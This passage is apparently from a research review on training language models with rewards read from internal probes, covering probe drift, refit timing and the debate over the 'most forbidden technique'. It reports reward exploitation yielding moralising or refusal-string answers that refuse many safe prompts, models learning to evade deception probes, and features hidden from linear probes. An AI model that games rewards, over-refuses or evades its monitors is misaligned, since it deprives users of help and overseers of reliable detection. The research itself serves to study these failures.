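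Freezing the reader made little difference over these 50 updates, but it clearly helped in Chu's shaping experiment. Here, refitting the difference of means after every update may have compensated for the drift.

The attached version also used a different kind of direction and a different loss, so the gap in harm can't be attributed to attachment alone. The evidence on detection is less confounded. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as a detached reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. In another control, they trained against a frozen reader and then added an attached term to the loss, which lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

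Freezing the reader can't prevent a policy from exploiting the reward, as longer training showed. With the frozen reader, Fel and colleagues continued to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. Harm stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still worked, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. But the answers to harmful prompts had become long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. The reward function had not changed, so this was exploitation of a fixed reward rather than steering. The penalty for diverging from the teacher was evidently too weak to prevent it. The attached version's text also degenerated, and its original probe failed.

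### Why a direction can rotate without breaking the probe

In the 50-update runs, the difference of means rotated under every kind of reward. With the attached probe, it rotated by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 degrees in Llama. With the frozen reader, it still rotated by about 50 degrees in Mistral, but the original probe's AUROC was 0.84.

A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are along the probe's direction and how much each class spreads out along it. Suppose harmful and safe texts differ on average by 1 in one feature, the only one the probe uses. If training adds a difference of 1.2 in a second feature, the direction between the class means rotates by 50 degrees, but every probe score stays the same.

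Rotation hurts the probe if it reduces the difference between the classes along the probe's direction. If that difference rotates by 50 degrees without changing length, only 64% of it remains along the original direction. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, this would reduce an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.77. An engineer therefore can't determine from the angle alone whether the probe has failed.

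The reward can also drift without any loss of ranking. If training raises every text's score by 0.3, the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold may now classify every text as harmful, which would lower balanced accuracy to 0.5. Such a shift could partly explain why balanced accuracy dropped to 0.57 in Countdown. It can't explain the harmlessness results, because they are measured by AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. After 400 updates with the attached probe, Mistral's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87.

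### How often to refit the readout

Refitting can keep a probe accurate if engineers do it faster than the features change. Fel and colleagues studied this timing in an image classifier, DINOv2, that had to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird appeared over land and every water bird over water, so the classifier could succeed using only the background. The researchers penalised its reliance on the background, using a direction estimated from pairs of images that showed the same bird on both backgrounds.

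When the penalized direction was fixed, the classifier came to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction addressed this, but only if it was done often enough. When it was recomputed every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the classifier came to rely on the background again after each one. These results are averages over ten seeds. Each run covered only five update periods, so the 50-step runs lasted just 250 steps.

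How often engineers need to refresh depends on how quickly reliance on the background returns. Suppose that after each refresh it returns towards its full level with a time constant of 500 steps. It would recover by about 10% in 50 steps, 63% in 500 and almost completely in 5,000. A higher learning rate would shorten the time constant, so engineers would have to refresh more often.

This was supervised training with a penalty on how the classifier used a feature, so the numbers don't carry over to language-model rewards. In one 975-step preference-training run with the language model OLMo-3-7B, features changed little between refits. Fel and colleagues refitted the direction every 10 steps and averaged it with the previous one. Although averaging made the direction lag, it stayed within three degrees of a fresh estimate throughout.

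Very frequent refitting can cause a different failure. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they recomputed the direction every 20 steps or more, a linear probe could still detect the feature as it returned. When they recomputed it every 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature, and a nonlinear probe could detect it almost perfectly. An engineer who used only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the feature was gone.

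This result comes from one seed, and the direction was removed from the network outright rather than through training on a reward. The same failure didn't appear in Mistral after Fel and colleagues trained it for 400 updates against a probe they refitted at each update. A nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02–0.04 higher than a new linear probe's, about the same gap as without any harm penalty.

### How far does reinforcement learning move features?

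The features can also drift when the reward doesn't depend on them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on mathematics. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained one per layer on activations from all 13 checkpoints so they could follow the same feature throughout training.

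The changes were small, gradual and larger in later layers. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. About ten features accounted for most of the change at layer 27, and those that grew were mostly about formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. Around 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps.

Even these small changes had a large effect on behaviour. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Average activations can hide drift because increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. The method also samples activations at the last token of the prompt, while a reward probe usually reads activations from the answer.

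*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their post-trained versions. On the text itself, the probes' average loss of class separation was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. For classes two standard deviations apart, this would reduce the AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.90. The features changed more at the position where the model gives its answer. In four of six model families, even probes fitted to the post-trained model did worse there on at least one set of texts.

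*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic. Probes for carried digits were about equally accurate across the models tested, with a small decline partway through the written reasoning. But pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly. A probe can therefore detect a quantity without identifying the direction the model uses to compute with it.

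A particular probe can stop working even when average drift is small. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of training on internal signals, describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues on a coding task that rewarded cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, reduced the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty didn't increase the drift. Training on the task reward can therefore make a probe on the policy's current activations unreliable, even if the policy gains nothing from changing what the probe reads.

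The layer results suggest reading the reward from an earlier layer if that layer represents the concept well enough. In the harmlessness runs, the difference of means rotated mostly at layer 19 and above, and little below about layer 12. An earlier layer gives less protection against this rotation when the score is attached, because the score's gradient also changes the layers before the probe.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

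Researchers also use probes to check whether a trained model is safe, and many worry that training on a probe will ruin it for this purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting dishonesty, the model may have become honest or the probe may have stopped working, and they can't tell which if the probe was their only test. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, call this a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure may become unreliable once it is used as a target.

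The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) replies in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal proxies are worse. Some goals may also be easier to specify internally, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it is being tested. It isn't yet clear that interpretability works as a final safety check, so preserving it for that purpose may have limited value. Nanda is more worried about probes that engineers refit regularly during training, because refitting pushes the model to become hard to probe at all.

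Critics commenting on Nanda's post focused on how companies would use the results. One argued that a developer who found a useful method would adopt it unless someone had already proved it harmful, even without an independent detector to check the outcome. Nanda thought leading companies were unlikely to adopt such a method soon because changing their training systems would be so much trouble. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most.

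The Goodfire experiments answer some of the factual questions in this argument, at least for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nanda didn't know whether a new probe would still work after training against a frozen one, but new linear probes did work in both language-model tasks. Nanda also didn't know how much harder a probe is to break without a gradient through it. Detaching the score, which removes that gradient, protected the original probe considerably. One commenter had predicted that detached rewards would do more harm than attached ones because their effects would generalise to more probes, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite.

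These results may depend on how easy it is for the policy to do what the designers want. Nanda expects training on internals to work best when good behaviour is an easy alternative to defeating the probe. In Countdown, an honest strategy earned full reward, and a model that is unsure of a claim can retract it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* contrasts such cases with a stress test by Gupta and Jenner that directly rewarded the behaviour the probe was meant to detect, and in which models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models read identical text, so that portion came from changed features even though the score was detached.

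Under the review's rule, developers may train on an internal signal if they keep other measures for validation that don't fail along with it. This would preserve much of what Mowshowitz wants to protect, but it is hard to know which measures are independent. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a second probe at another layer would have been a poor safeguard. A newly fitted probe was a better safeguard, but fitting one requires examples whose labels the developers can still trust.

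Much of the favourable evidence comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it has released a training platform, Silico, in private beta and promoted it with a reproduction of RLFR. Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their largely favourable results will hold for the largest models and longest training runs. They also warn that an intervention that is harmless in a short run can defeat its own monitor in a longer one, even with a frozen reader.
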